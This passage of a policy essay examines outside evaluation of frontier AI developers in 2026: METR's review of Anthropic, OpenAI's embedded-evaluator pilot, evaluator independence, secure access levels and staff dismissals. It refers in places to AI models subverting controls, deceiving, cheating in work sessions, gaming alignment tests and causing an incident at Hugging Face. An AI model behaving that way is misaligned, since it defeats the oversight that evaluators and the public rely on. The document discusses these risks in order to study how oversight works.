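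Even so, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but a reader would probably have imagined a figure further below two.

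In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outside review is most useful in borderline cases like this, because Anthropic has a strong incentive to conclude that its models fall below the threshold.

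### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls. It will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during staff use, and whether monitors could spot the reasoning behind it. METR plans to test OpenAI's monitors and to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that its own tests missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish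 some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI approves who takes part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no money, only the computing, equipment and workspace it needs. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

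| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, and some of what employees tell the team |
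| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Samples and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The last restriction in the table is serious. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal model in December, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

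Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find that in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of a true account when no record of the event survives.

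NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but regards the pilot as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

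The difference matters because some dangers are visible only from inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo called for the same access as an employee and then accepted less. That may have been sensible, since six people with partial access will learn more than if nobody had access, but it also shows that the developer has the stronger bargaining position.

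### Independence without authority

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is the sharpest criticism of these arrangements, and it was published before most of them had begun. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

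METR is more financially independent of the companies it assesses than an accounting firm is, because companies normally pay their own auditors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. Other critics quoted in the article still see possible conflicts of interest, point to failures in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

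METR's record suggests that friendship hasn't stopped it from publicly criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with similar results.

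Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study that covered four developers, depended heavily on their consent. The companies approved which non-public facts appeared, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also acknowledged that its working relationships influenced how it handled disputes over redactions. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners for asking questions it dislikes. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, though it can embarrass the company, which matters because Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public.

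### Letting evaluators in safely

Companies have a good reason to limit access, because giving more outsiders access to a secret model creates more ways to steal it. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview apparently got in through one of Anthropic's vendors, and evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

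In Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, tries to make this risk easier to manage. The framework draws on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. It sorts access into three levels:

- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator sends requests and sees the answers, with only basic documentation.
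- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and may be able to train it further.
- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator can examine the weights, the training data and the company's own findings.

Artificial Analysis can measure guessing with AL1, but an evaluator who wants to know whether training rewarded deception needs some of what AL2 and AL3 provide. That added access can make theft more serious, because someone who copies the weights at AL3 has the whole model, while little can be stolen at AL1.

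Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate the severity of each risk for different kinds of access, match each risk with precautions, and assign responsibility for those precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. An evaluator studying a model's refusals, for example, would get only the access needed for that job and would lose it when the job ended.

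When someone requests access, a company can set conditions that address its specific concerns, which is better than simply agreeing or refusing. If it worries that an evaluator might copy the weights, it could have her work on the company's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic. Evaluators can take precautions too. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work on unreleased models discuss them only by codename.

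The framework helps less with disagreements about power. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "sufficient access", a term Hurel and colleagues deliberately don't define. A developer could follow every security recommendation and still decline to show evaluators a training run that went wrong. The framework also doesn't cover open-weight models or access by governments.

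### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was part of his job.

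OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has a fair general point, since no company could share its most sensitive research with outsiders if employees ignored the rules for sharing it. A careless message about an unreleased model could also do real harm. But OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell a reckless disclosure from a useful one that embarrassed management.

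The dismissals may affect what evaluators can learn, whichever side is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the matter had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Five weeks later, OpenAI's pilot made conversations with employees one of the evaluators' sources. An engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a switched-off monitor now has reason to wonder whether she is allowed to. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by writing a clear rule on what staff may tell an approved evaluator and by letting its board's committee review the three cases.

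### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that it dropped its commitment to pause.

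METR's findings support part of this. A company whose models improve about twice as fast as they did a year or two ago, largely because of AI, is moving towards what it warns about. Amodei has said as much, and in September he called for the whole industry to slow down. His defenders can make the familiar argument that a careful company loses influence by stopping alone, and can add that Anthropic opened itself to METR before OpenAI had announced any evaluators. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

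The number of signatures adds little to the argument, because most signers have no more access to Anthropic's systems than anyone else. They also range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may not agree on what a safe company would do. Someone who thinks nobody should build self-improving AI will call every frontier developer unsafe, however honest its reports. Anthropic could be more trustworthy than its rivals and still be far from trustworthy enough, given the danger.

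### Public opinion

Large surveys found low confidence in AI companies even before the events of 2026. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten had little or none. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and more than half had little or no confidence, so ignorance of the technology can't be the only reason for the public's doubts.

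Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI systems rather than companies. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust the systems, yet 66 per cent used AI regularly. Baier's distinction explains this gap. People can rely on a tool because it is convenient or their employer expects it, without believing that anyone behind it cares about their interests.

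A company could raise such figures with better advertising, and an honest report of a serious incident might lower them, so they are a poor target for policy. They are still a useful warning to any company that expects customers to accept identity checks and stored conversations on faith.

### What checking can replace

Checking works best when it concerns a specific fact, documented in a record the company can't secretly change. A customer who holds the only keys to her stored conversations doesn't have to trust a promise that nobody will read them. An evaluator with access to computing records could confirm that a training run stopped on the day the company said it did. A developer that requires a hardware security key no longer has to trust a user to keep her password secret.

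Evaluators can also check some general claims by sampling. If one in 100 of a model's work sessions contained serious cheating, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. But the evaluator has to choose the sample. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates, and however carefully the investigators read, they couldn't learn about the weeks they didn't see.

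Some questions have no reliable test yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran the test and reported the score honestly, but interpreting the score takes judgement. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can debate it, which is hard to reconcile with redacting most of it.

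Verification also can't guarantee future behavior. An identity check can't show that an approved biologist will still mean well next year, and an audit can't show that a company will keep its word when a rival overtakes it. Serious consequences for breaking a promise can help. A contract with penalties would bind a company more strongly than a blog post, and a legal duty would bind it more strongly than either, because the company couldn't decide on its own to drop it.

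When a company can't publish the evidence, outside checking means the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is usually an improvement, because METR doesn't earn more if Anthropic looks safe. The improvement would be larger if a second organisation with no ties to METR read the same unredacted material and wrote its own conclusion before seeing METR's.
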